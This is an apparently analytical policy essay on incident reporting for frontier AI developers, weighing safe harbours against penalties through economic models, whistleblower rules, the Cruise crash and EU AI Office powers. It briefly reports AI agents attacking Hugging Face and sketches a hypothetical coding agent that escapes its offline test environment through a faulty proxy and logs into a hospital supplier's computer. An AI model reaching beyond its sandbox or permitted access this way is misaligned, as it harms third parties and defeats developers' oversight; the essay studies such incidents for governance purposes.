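For the EU, LawAI suggests either a safe harbour that protects the reporting company from sanctions, as in aviation, or a softer version that the AI Office could adopt through guidance. The Office would say that it trusts transparent providers more, treats those that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will focus on monitoring them rather than punishing them.

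Guidance would be quicker than changing the law, but a developer would rely on the Commission to keep its word. The condition is also demanding, since a company that reports nine incidents and overlooks a tenth can't be sure it still qualifies.

LawAI has no incidents of its own to report and nothing obvious to gain from a waiver of fines. It wants protection for developers who report, in addition to stronger duties. Its recommended changes to SB 53 would require developers to report near misses and let Cal OES compel records and testimony, and they include no safe harbour. At a discussion of the 2026 containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold, who runs LawAI's work on US law and policy, said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient".

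The industry takes a different position on near misses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that the law should require reports only of precisely defined incidents and that voluntary channels suit near misses better. The Forum reasons that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, so an overly broad mandate could discourage early warnings. It could also bury serious reports among trivial ones. The Forum also wants companies to be free to join a sharing scheme without triggering a duty to report to a regulator. It calls for "clearer frameworks and protections" but doesn't say which penalties a government should waive.

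The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which would have to file the reports and could be fined. The Forum also runs the kind of voluntary scheme it recommends. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, though it gives no examples. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments, so a near miss reported only through its scheme would help other developers but would not reach regulators.

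The LawAI and Forum proposals may differ less in practice than they appear to. LawAI would require developers in California to report near misses and other events that they themselves consider materially relevant to public safety, public health or national security. To punish a company for not reporting an event, the state would have to show what the company believed about it. This duty would depend on developers' goodwill almost as much as a voluntary channel does, so a safe harbour could be useful under either proposal.

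Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) show less interest in protecting developers in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request before California enacted SB 53. They note that people sometimes fail to file even mandatory reports, such as those on adverse reactions to vaccines, and that reporting systems may work better with "safe harbors or other incentives to report". A footnote mentions the limited immunity from enforcement that encourages voluntary reports in aviation, but they don't recommend immunity for AI developers. The safe harbour they discuss at length would protect outside researchers who test models, and they explicitly distinguish it from proposals to protect developers. The lead writers work at a university and a think tank, so they face no fines themselves, though academics who test models would benefit from the protection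 for researchers.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed session of 36 experts, some from frontier AI companies, in December 2025. Participants thought that punitive regimes discourage disclosure, that purely mandatory ones may produce poor reports written only to comply, and that purely voluntary ones miss serious harms. The document recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses, much like the Forum, though it doesn't claim that the participants agreed. It also recommends a safe harbour from antitrust law, which can penalise competitors for cooperating. This would help companies warn one another but wouldn't protect a company that reports its own failure to a regulator.

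### How to build a safe harbour for AI incidents

None of these proposals is detailed enough to enact. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that existing designs for AI reporting systems pursue different and sometimes conflicting goals. A legislature that wanted a safe harbour would have to settle at least six matters.

A safe harbour would first have to define which events it covers. Protecting only reports that no law requires would reward companies for doing something extra, but developers often can't tell whether the law requires a report, as the Hugging Face breach showed. If a company reported an event voluntarily and the regulator later decided that reporting was mandatory, the company would lose its protection just when it needed it. A safe harbour that covers reports whether or not a duty applied would avoid this.

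The deadline has to be short enough for the warning to be useful. The Forum objects to deadlines that assume the company has finished its analysis, since these produce unreliable reports. A statute could require a brief notice within days and a full account later, and withdraw the protection if the company never files the full account. It could also deny protection to a company that reports only after the event has become public. That rule would probably have excluded OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face announced the attack first.

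Some conduct should not qualify for protection. Few people would protect a company that caused harm deliberately or lied in its report, and Kolt and colleagues would pair a safe harbour with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Recklessness is harder to exclude, because after an accident almost any failure can look like a risk someone should have foreseen. California's Attorney General has called the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable. If an exclusion depends on foreseeability, a company writing a report can't know whether it will be protected.

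The value of protection depends mostly on its form. Under a waiver, the regulator gives up the fine for a failure the company reports, whereas a bar on evidence only stops it from using the report itself to prove a violation. The bar may protect the company very little if the regulator can read the report, demand the underlying logs and base a fine on those. A stronger bar would also exclude evidence the regulator found by following up the report. The regulator would then have to prove that it obtained its evidence some other way, and a company could try to block an investigation by reporting early and widely. A waiver is simpler, and it can leave the regulator free to order repairs or restrict a model.

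A waiver's value depends on which penalties it covers. In the EU, it could save a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. In California, a waiver limited to SB 53 would save at most $1 million per violation. That waiver would have helped OpenAI little, because the two claims in the state's suit are based on other laws.

Confidentiality depends partly on who receives the report. The Future Society suggests trusted intermediaries that collect information on incidents and near misses from companies and governments and pass it on without names. It also warns that enforcement powers would damage the cooperative relationship between developers and the government institutes that test their models. In Illinois, by contrast, incident reports will go directly to the official who can sue. Kolt and colleagues would hide a developer's identity from other developers but not from governments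 that can keep the information secure. They concede that readers may guess the identity anyway, which would happen often because there are so few frontier developers.

A regulator's waiver also doesn't stop victims or campaigners from suing. Kolt and colleagues would protect companies from "legal liability arising from participation in the reporting framework", which could mean liability for making the report or for the incident it describes. Protection from the second kind would take away an injured person's claim for compensation. A statute could instead keep the report itself out of court but let plaintiffs use the developer's logs and witnesses.

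A narrow and a broad safe harbour might settle these matters as follows.

| Choice | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Only events that no law requires the developer to report | Any incident or near miss, whether or not a duty applies |
| Deadline | Full report within 5 days of discovery | Notice within 5 days, full account within 60 |
| Excluded conduct | Negligence, deliberate harm, false reports | Deliberate harm, false reports |
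| Protection | Regulator can't use the report as evidence | Regulator waives fines but can order repairs |
| Recipient | The authority that imposes fines | A separate body that shares findings without names |
| Private lawsuits | No effect | Plaintiffs can't use the report, but can use other evidence |

### A near miss under both versions

Suppose a developer tests a coding agent over a weekend in an environment that should have no internet access. The agent gets online through a badly configured proxy server and logs in to a hospital supplier's computer with a password that someone had left in public code. It lists the files but doesn't copy or change anything before the test ends. On Thursday, an engineer notices the login in the test records. She also finds a month-old message in which a colleague warned about the proxy server, and a manager's reply that the repair could wait until after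 the next product release.

The developer probably has no duty to report this in California, since nobody was hurt and the agent did not clearly deceive anyone. In the EU, whether the developer must report it depends on whether the login was a "serious" cybersecurity breach.

Under the narrow version, the company's lawyers would see several problems. If the AI Office decided the breach was serious, the safe harbour would never have applied. If it did apply, the manager's reply might count as negligence and remove the protection. Even if the protection held, the AI Office could ask for the internal messages and use them instead of the report. The lawyers might well advise the company to say nothing, or to describe the agent's route to the internet and leave out the earlier warning.

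Under the broad version, the company could include the warning without risking a fine. The body that receives the report would then learn that the company knew about the weakness and postponed the repair to meet a release date. This is more useful than a description of one faulty server, because other developers under similar pressure may be postponing similar repairs.

However, the company would pay no fine for ignoring the warning for a month. And the hospital supplier might never learn that an AI agent had been on its computer, unless the statute protected only developers who told affected parties.

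### What the Code of Practice already offers

Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI interprets this to mean that a report does not by itself lead to a fine or liability. This helps somewhat when the duty to report is unclear, because a developer can report anyway without admitting fault.

The no-admission rule doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report. The final report required by the Code must identify the safeguards that failed, which could show the AI Office where to look for breaches of other obligations. The dates in it could reveal that the company reported late, which could itself lead to a fine.

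In the invented case, the developer could comply with much of the Code without mentioning the manager's reply. It could name the faulty proxy server as the failed safeguard without explaining why nobody had repaired it. The no-admission rule gives the developer little reason to volunteer that information.

Developers might also see a risk in their reports reaching the United States. LawAI notes that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets European regulators share information from these reports with their American counterparts, and counts this as a benefit. But the Commission's promise doesn't bind an American attorney general, so a report made under the Code could support a lawsuit there unless the terms of the exchange prevented it.

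### Objections and replies

A safe harbour could let a company take a risk it knows to be unacceptable, report the result and avoid any penalty. Supporters can reply that the regulator could still order repairs, and that the statute could withhold protection from a company that repeats a failure it has already reported. A company could then escape penalties only once for each kind of failure, which may be acceptable for a near miss but hardly for an incident that kills someone. Excluding all reckless conduct would answer the objection more fully, but it would discourage companies from mentioning ignored warnings, which are often what a regulator most needs to hear about. A safe harbour limited to near misses seems easier to defend than one that also covers serious harm.

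Confidential reports can also hide hazards from the people they threaten. For California, LawAI proposes letting Cal OES send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability and publish anonymised findings quickly as well as once a year. This would help other companies more than the public, who would learn that a hazard exists but not whose product has it. Bommasani and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to spot technological harms. They note that lawsuits eventually exposed what tobacco companies knew about smoking. That is a good reason not to let a safe harbour keep a developer's internal records out of court. Keeping only the report itself out of court would harm the public much less.

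The third objection is that developers shouldn't get a reward for obeying the law. If a statute already requires a report, a waiver gives up fines in exchange for something the state was owed anyway. But the state is owed only what the statute requires, which in California is very little. A legislature could keep the penalty for failing to report and waive fines for other failures only when a company describes them more fully than the law requires. The developer in the example would then get nothing for reporting the login but have a reason to include the manager's reply.

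This reply assumes that fear of punishment keeps developers from being candid, and there is little evidence for that. Doctors who fail to report vaccine reactions, the example Bommasani and colleagues give, may be busy rather than afraid. OpenAI apparently didn't tell the AI Office about RubyGems, but it may have thought it had no duty to report, or wanted to avoid bad publicity. A waiver of fines would not have removed either reason.

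## The case for penalties that make silence costlier than reporting

A company that fears bad publicity will report an incident only if it expects staying silent to turn out worse. Supporters of penalties therefore argue that a company reports when somebody is likely to discover the incident anyway and the consequences of being caught hiding it are much worse than those of admitting it.

Supporters of a safe harbour and supporters of penalties both want a company that reports to be better off than one that conceals. A safe harbour would reduce what a company risks by reporting, while penalties would increase what it risks by staying silent. A simple economic model shows the limits of each approach.

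### How lenient a regulator can be

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) consider firms deciding whether to do something harmful. A regulator examines each firm with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on any firm it catches, so a firm that keeps quiet expects to pay *p* × *s*. A firm that reports itself pays a smaller sanction, *r*, and avoids the examination. A firm that cares only about its average costs will report itself if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.

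Suppose the regulator catches one violator in five and the fine is $1 million. A violator that stays silent pays $200,000 on average, so it will report if the regulator charges just under $200,000 for a reported violation.

This discount hardly weakens deterrence. A firm that could gain $150,000 from a violation would have complied before the discount, because it expected to lose $200,000, and it would still comply now. If the fine for a reported violation were only $50,000, the same firm would commit the violation, report it and keep $100,000. A safe harbour that waives the whole fine has the same weakness, at least for deliberate violations.

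Self-reporting also saves the regulator money. If 100 of 1,000 factories have illegally dumped waste, a regulator that inspects a fifth of all factories must make 200 inspections. If the 100 violators report themselves, it only has to inspect a fifth of the remaining 900, or 180. This saving would be small for an AI regulator because there are so few frontier developers. It would benefit mainly from learning about incidents early, which Kaplow and Shavell mention only in a footnote about toxic spills.

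The model also extends to several offences of differing severity, where a firm might confess to a small one to hide a large one. The best policy is then to examine most often the firms that report nothing, less often those that report minor harm, and never those that report the worst harm. For AI, this implies that a developer that never reports anything should receive the most scrutiny, though developers currently have some reason to expect the opposite.

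The discount should also depend on what the authorities already know. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one when they have a lot. After Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, the chance that somebody would trace the agents to OpenAI was probably high. If that chance was 90 percent and the fine was $1 million, a company that reported itself would pay up to $900,000 under their model.

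In the model every violator reports, but in practice some don't. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount may be too small, that firms may underestimate the risk of punishment or not know they have broken a rule, and that some firms may know they are unlikely to be caught. All of these could apply to AI developers. The last seems especially likely for incidents inside a company's own systems, where there is no victim to complain.

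### When a report costs more than the fine

The model includes the sanction but leaves out the other losses a company can suffer from reporting. A developer that admits losing control of an AI model may face lawsuits, lose customers or have to delay a release. Call these losses *L*, and assume for now that they are the same whether the company reports the incident or someone else exposes it.

A company that reports pays *r* + *L*. A company that conceals the incident pays *s* + *L* if it is caught, so it expects to pay *p* × (*s* + *L*). If the regulator charges nothing for a reported incident, the company will report only if *L* is no more than *p* × (*s* + *L*), which means that

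*p* ≥ *L* / (*s* + *L*).

Suppose reporting would cost a developer $10 million in losses other than fines. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the developer reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent. With the EU's maximum fine, which is $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, it reports if it thinks the chance is at least 10/610, or about 1.6 percent.

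The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The losses are hypothetical and the fines are the legal maximums, which a regulator may never impose.

| Maximum fine for concealment | Needed chance of discovery if *L* is $10 million | If *L* is $100 million | If *L* is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California, one violation) | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| $3 million (New York and Illinois, later violations) | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |
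| $30 million (proposed federal bill, report 30 days late) | 25% | 77% | 97% |
| $600 million (EU, turnover of $20 billion) | 1.6% | 14% | 63% |

In this model, California's fine gives a developer almost no incentive to report unless it expects to be found out anyway. The EU's fine is a much stronger incentive, but it may still not outweigh the $1 billion cost of a report that delays an important release.

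The calculation already assumes no fine for a reported incident, so waiving California's fine can't lower these percentages. If the chance of discovery were 20 percent and *L* were $10 million, California would have to pay the developer $7.8 million to make reporting worthwhile. On the same assumptions, under the EU's maximum fine, the regulator could charge a company up to $112 million for a reported incident and still leave it better off than if it had stayed silent.

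Legal uncertainty weakens every fine as a deterrent. If a developer sees only a one-in-four chance that a court would find it had a duty to report, a $600 million fine counts as $150 million, and the chance of discovery needed to make silence costlier than reporting rises from 1.6 to about 6 percent. Clearer definitions of a reportable incident would therefore strengthen existing fines without raising them.

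The other losses may also differ between a company that reports and one that someone else exposes. If a confidential report cost the developer only $1 million, while public exposure still cost it $10 million, California's fine would be enough to make silence costlier than reporting at a 9 percent chance of discovery. Without that confidentiality, the state would need a fine of $100 million to do the same. This supports protecting developers who report, though more through confidentiality than through a waiver of fines.

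Concealing an incident can also raise the cost of exposure if customers, courts or regulators stop trusting the company. If concealment raised that cost from $10 million to $50 million and a report still cost $10 million, the chance of exposure needed to make silence costlier than reporting under California's fine would fall from 91 to about 20 percent. A regulator could therefore make a small fine more effective by adding a consequence that matters more to the company, such as losing permission to operate.

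### The incentive not to look

A company can affect the chance of discovery, which we have so far treated as outside its control. When it searches its own operations for problems, it creates logs, emails and witnesses that a regulator may later find.

During an expensive environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) recounts that the state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure, although the state would never have known of the violations without the review.

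Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, restates her 1994 argument that a company that monitors its staff may deter some crimes but makes its own punishment more likely for the rest. This is because American law traditionally holds a company liable for crimes its employees commit at work, even if it tried to prevent them and reported them afterwards. If monitoring raises the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent and the fine is $1 million, the company's expected fine for each crime that still happens rises from $100,000 to $500,000. To make up for this, the law would have to cut the fine for companies that monitor to $200,000 or less, unless monitoring prevented enough crimes to pay for itself.

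Raising the fine for every company would make this worse. If the fine were $10 million, the expected fine would rise from $1 million to $5 million, so a company would have even more reason not to monitor. A legislature that wants companies to look for problems has to increase the difference between the penalties for companies that look and companies that don't.

In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Kraakman design a system around this difference. They separate preventive measures, which make misconduct harder, from policing measures such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make punishment more likely. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, generally works well for prevention because the company knows best which precautions are worth their cost. For policing, Arlen and Kraakman generally prefer explicit duties. They recommend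 high penalties that fall substantially for companies that meet those duties.

Even a company that does everything right would pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an incident caused $10 million of harm and had a 50 percent chance of being detected, the company would pay $20 million. Without this penalty, a company could monitor diligently and report every incident but have little reason to make incidents rarer.

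In practice, discounts for reporting can easily be too small. Arlen argues that the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations give companies too little credit for finding and reporting crimes, especially large companies whose managers were involved. She notes that crimes at publicly held firms lasted about as long after the guidelines took effect as before, which suggests that companies weren't catching them sooner. According to the sentencing commission's data, an average of only one convicted firm a year had reported itself. This is weaker evidence, because prosecutors often decide not to charge firms that report themselves, so those firms aren't in the data.

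### Making ignorance expensive

Pfaff and Sanchirico treat the problem as how to set two fines. In one of their examples, a regulator detects 30 percent of violations at firms that have investigated themselves and 15 percent at firms that haven't. If a violation does $300,000 of harm, the regulator could fine the first group $1 million and the second group $2 million. Firms in both groups would then expect to pay $300,000 per violation, so a firm could investigate itself without raising its expected fine.

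A regulator usually can't see how hard a firm has looked for violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose inferring this from how the violation came to light. In the same example, among the firms the regulator catches, 70 percent of those that investigated are caught through a revealing internal document, compared with 20 percent of those that didn't. The regulator can therefore set a lower fine when it finds such a document and a much higher one when it doesn't. The article gives these fines as one-third of the harm and eight times the harm, but the first figure appears to be an error, because the arithmetic works only if it is one and a third times the harm.

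For AI, this would mean a lower fine when a regulator finds an incident in the developer's own logs than when the victim reports it. A developer that learned from an outside company what its agents had been doing would face the higher fine. The usual instinct is the opposite, to penalize a developer more harshly when its internal documents are incriminating.

The regulator would need to know roughly how much investigation raises the chance of detection. Pfaff and Sanchirico are fairly optimistic that it could find out by asking firms, because each firm in a large industry knows its answer is one of many and so has little reason to lie. That wouldn't hold for frontier AI, where a handful of companies would supply the data used to set their own fines.

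They also suggest an extra fine when a regulator finds a problem that the firm would have fixed if it had looked. This punishes the firm for its ignorance, which is close to what some critics want for AI developers.

Under SB 53, a developer that assesses internal-use risk less thoroughly currently has less to report. LawAI objects that the risk summaries sent to Cal OES cover only the assessments a developer chooses to conduct. It would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on each category of catastrophic risk, so that a developer would have to address a category even if it had not planned to study it.

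Under LawAI's proposed duty to maintain reasonable incident detection, a developer that failed to notice its agents attacking another company could be in breach even if it reported promptly after the victim called. LawAI also proposes letting Cal OES direct a developer to investigate specified questions, and requiring developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. Without the preservation rule, a detection duty would encourage some companies to look for incidents and then delete what they found.

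Someone would have to decide what counts as reasonable detection. A vague standard would leave developers guessing, while a detailed one could soon be out of date or become a set of procedures that a company follows without learning much. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance continued. A detection duty would probably work best if it named a few things an inspector can check, such as whether the developer logs its agents' internet traffic and how quickly someone reviews the alerts.

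### Whistleblowers and the chance of discovery

Regulators can't station an inspector at every test, but a developer's staff are already there. Suppose 30 employees know about a concealed incident and each has an independent 2 percent chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one does is about 45 percent. If only five people know, it falls to about 10 percent.

The size of the fine again makes a large difference in this invented example. When *L* is $10 million, each of the 30 employees would need about an 8 percent chance of speaking up to reach the 91 percent chance of detection that California's fine requires. Under the EU's maximum fine, one employee with a 2 percent chance of speaking up would be enough.

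SB 53 is meant to make reporting less risky for employees. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the statute. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported at least monthly updates. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

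The protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who sees an alarming log may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and many AI incidents don't appear to break any law.

The AI Office's whistleblower tool lets people report anonymously and directly to the regulator. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), people with a professional connection to a provider can submit a report in any EU language through a secure inbox, follow its progress and answer questions without giving their names. Their answers can fill gaps in the first tip, which rarely contains everything an investigator needs. The general complaints tool and the channel for companies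 that build on general-purpose models are not anonymous.

Anonymity has limits in a small team. If four people ran a test, their employer may be able to guess which of them reported it, even if the AI Office keeps that person's name secret.

Whistleblowing can also give a company more reason not to look for problems. An internal investigation increases the number of people who know what happened, and Pfaff and Sanchirico list whistleblowing among the reasons that self-investigation makes detection more likely. A company worried about leaks could investigate less, or tell fewer employees what it found. Whistleblower protection therefore needs to be paired with something like a duty to detect problems, so that a company can't reduce its risk by keeping its staff ignorant.

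### The Cruise robotaxi crash

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, filed a mandatory report that left out the most important fact.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle ran over her and stopped. Its detection system didn't register that she was underneath, so the vehicle tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

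Cruise had to report crashes like this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise employees summarised the crash on a video call with NHTSA the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing.

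That afternoon Cruise filed its written report, which had to describe events before, during and after the crash. The report didn't mention the dragging either. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but it didn't correct the written report, even in a further report ten days after the crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars on October 24, three weeks after the crash. The department said the vehicles weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It also said Cruise had at first shown officials only video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless operations in the rest of the country.

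The federal penalties came about a year later. In September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024) and required it to submit a plan for improving its crash reporting (CarPro, *GM's Cruise Fined $2 Million for Falsifying Crash Records*). In November, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that the company cooperated, set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.

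In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It cited the time and money that expansion would take and growing competition.

#### Whether the fines or the permits mattered more

The fines can't explain what Cruise did in 2023, because they came after it had taken its driverless cars off the road. The permit suspension had a much faster and larger effect. It closed the company's driverless service in its home state, while the two federal penalties totaled $2 million.

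It is harder to say whether the suspension made Cruise more candid. The US Attorney's Office credits the company with a thorough internal investigation, which it made public, and with sharing information the government could not otherwise have obtained. But Cruise offered this cooperation after learning of the government's investigation, so fear of prosecution could also explain it. The suspension also punished unsafe driving and misleading disclosure together, so other companies couldn't tell how much of the penalty was for the omission. General Motors closed the business more than a year later, partly because of cost.

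The Cruise case also fits the economic model badly. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the day it filed the incomplete report, so the regulator was almost certain to learn of the dragging. A company weighing its expected costs would have included the dragging in the report. Perhaps Cruise's staff assumed the video was enough, or worried more about a written admission than about the regulator. Penalties work only if the people writing a report think about them, and a report due the next day leaves little time for that.

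NHTSA has since relaxed the order that required the report. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. The extra time should reduce careless omissions, but it also gives a company's lawyers longer to edit the description.

#### What AI regulators could suspend

The AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU, a power somewhat like California's over robotaxis. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to be more common than large fines in the first year of enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its operator proves that it complies could hurt more than a fine. The threat of a restriction might work for a model that a developer sells in Europe, but it would be weaker for one that the developer uses only internally in the United States.

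SB 53 doesn't require a permit to train or release a model, so California has no permit to suspend under that law. It would have to rely on a small fine or ask a court for an order under other laws, as it did in its suit against OpenAI.

### Whether harsh penalties make reports worse

Severe penalties strengthen the objection that fear of punishment leads to uninformative reports and less testing, because they give a company more reason to let its lawyers write the report. Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on whole firms might discourage monitoring for misconduct within professional firms such as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its conviction.

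Supporters can reply that penalties should apply to misleading omissions as well as to missing reports. Cruise filed its report on time and still faced a criminal charge, because the form specifically asked what happened after the crash. SB 53 asks only for a short and plain statement, which would make a similar omission much harder to punish. A better form might ask when anyone at the company first knew of the weakness, who decided not to fix it, and whether the same thing had happened before, so that even a brief answer would have to either disclose these facts or be false.

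The Cruise case also gives some reason to doubt that companies report as little as possible because fines are severe. Cruise left out the dragging even though the fines it eventually paid were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. It may have been more afraid of publicity or of losing its permits, and both risks would remain if a regulator abolished fines.

But detailed questions help only when the regulator knows what to ask. Nobody designing an AI incident form can foresee every way a model might escape a test, and a company can answer a fixed list truthfully while omitting something it doesn't cover. A discount for reporting can add to the problem. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might disclose its less serious violations to distract the regulator from the worst ones. The regulator would have to keep examining some of the companies that report, which would use up part of the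 savings Kaplow and Shavell promise.

The charge that penalties discourage monitoring is easier to answer if the penalties are as uneven as Arlen and Kraakman propose. A developer that searched properly and reported fully would pay much less than one that did neither. Its lawyers would then have a reason to advise including the embarrassing email. This depends on the developer believing that the regulator will give the discount, and after a serious incident the public will press the regulator not to.

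## The case for matching enforcement to the developer's conduct

A developer that reports a failure this year will deal with the same regulator next year. It therefore has more at stake than a reduction in a single fine, and it can judge from past treatment whether the regulator keeps its promises.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) base an enforcement strategy on this continuing relationship. The regulator begins with persuasion, gets tougher if the firm doesn't cooperate, and eases off once the firm has fixed the problem. It also holds a severe sanction in reserve and makes sure firms know about it.

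They recommend starting gently because managers have mixed motives. In his fieldwork on drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes, Braithwaite met managers who cared only about money, but he also saw profit-making nursing homes agree to costly improvements in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Treating cooperative managers as cheats insults them, and they may stop trying to do more than the law requires. But some firms will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion. The regulator often can't tell in advance which kind of firm it is dealing with, so it bases its response on how the firm behaves.

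Persuasion also costs less than litigation, and it suits industries where technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules. It can also give regulators better information. Nursing home staff often told inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders about problems that head office had refused to fix, while inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned little.

A regulator also needs milder sanctions. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, it will almost never use that power, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend an "enforcement pyramid", a series of increasingly harsh steps such as a warning letter, a civil fine, prosecution and loss of a licence. Most cases should be resolved at the mildest step.

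### The repeated game

Scholz (1984) explains in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* why even a purely selfish firm might cooperate. He compares two air pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, and cost much less. In the other, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest device the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could.

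Both sides would prefer the first outcome, but each has reason to distrust the other. The agency may relax its rules and find that the firm lied about its emissions. The firm may pay for its own solution and find that the agency still wants the legally required equipment. In a single encounter, each is safer expecting the worst. Scholz's solution is for the agency to play "tit for tat", being lenient with firms that complied last time and strict with firms that didn't.

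Suppose a developer gets a payoff of 5 in a year when it evades a lenient regulator, 3 in a year when both cooperate, and 1 in a year of strict enforcement. These numbers have the same relative spacing as the costs in Scholz's pollution example. Let *w* be the weight the developer gives to next year compared with this one, so a payoff of 3 is worth 3*w* today if it comes next year and 3*w*² if it comes the year after.

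A developer that always cooperates gets

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + ... = 3 / (1 − *w*).

If it evades, and the regulator finds out by the end of the year and is strict for ever after, it gets

5 + *w* + *w*² + ... = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

Cooperation is at least as good as evasion when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 0.5. A developer that evades gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year, compared with one that cooperates. At a weight of 0.5, the later losses add up to 2 in present value, which equals this year's gain.

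If the regulator needs two years to discover the evasion, the developer collects 5 twice before strict enforcement begins, and the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*². The weight must be at least the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. A developer with a weight of 0.6 would cooperate if discovery took one year, because cooperation is worth 7.5 and evasion 6.5. If discovery took two years, it would evade, because evasion would be worth 8.9. Late discovery weakens the incentive to cooperate because the developer collects the higher payoff for longer and the punishment is further away when it decides.

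Permanent strictness simplifies the arithmetic but is poor policy, because a firm that can never regain the regulator's trust has no reason to reform. Under tit for tat, an evader can return to lenient treatment by complying for a year while the regulator is still strict. That year is the developer's worst, with a payoff of −1 on the same scale, because it has to make the repairs and undergo the scrutiny at the same time.

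A developer that evades once and then repairs the damage gets 5 this year and −1 next year, instead of 3 in each. It gains 2 now and loses 4 next year, so the required weight on next year is again 0.5. Forgiveness therefore doesn't weaken deterrence here, as long as the regulator waits for the repair. If the regulator returned to leniency after one ordinary strict year, the developer would lose only 2 next year, and any company that values next year less than this one would gain by evading. The strict period should also be longer if the evasion went undiscovered for longer, because one year of supervised repair is not enough to deter two years of hidden evasion.

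Scholz estimates *w* from companies' cost of capital. A cost of 20 percent a year gives a weight of about 0.8, above the 0.5 threshold. The effective weight falls to 0.64 if discovery takes two years and 0.51 if it takes three, both still high enough. If discovery takes four years, the weight falls to 0.41 and the company would evade.

A delay of a few months, as with the intrusion into the Australian health portal, would hardly matter to such a company. Failures during internal use could stay hidden for much longer.

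The weight also depends on whether the developer expects another round. If it gives next year's profits a weight of 0.8 but thinks the rules have only a 60 percent chance of surviving that long, the effective weight is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Scholz argues that firms close to bankruptcy likewise care little about future treatment. The same may be true of a developer that believes its survival depends on its next release.

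### The AI Office's powers in order

The EU's AI Office has something close to the range of sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. Its main powers, in rough order of severity, are:

1. **Informal dialogue.** The office and the developer discuss compliance without a formal demand.
2. **Request for information.** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can demand documents and answers. According to Mondaq, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
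3. **Model evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, the office can test the model itself under Article 92. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can do so before release.
4. **Required measures.** The office can order the developer to correct a failure.
5. **Market restriction.** In serious cases, it can limit the model's availability in the EU.
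6. **Fine.** The Commission can fine a developer that broke the Act intentionally or negligently, taking into account the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

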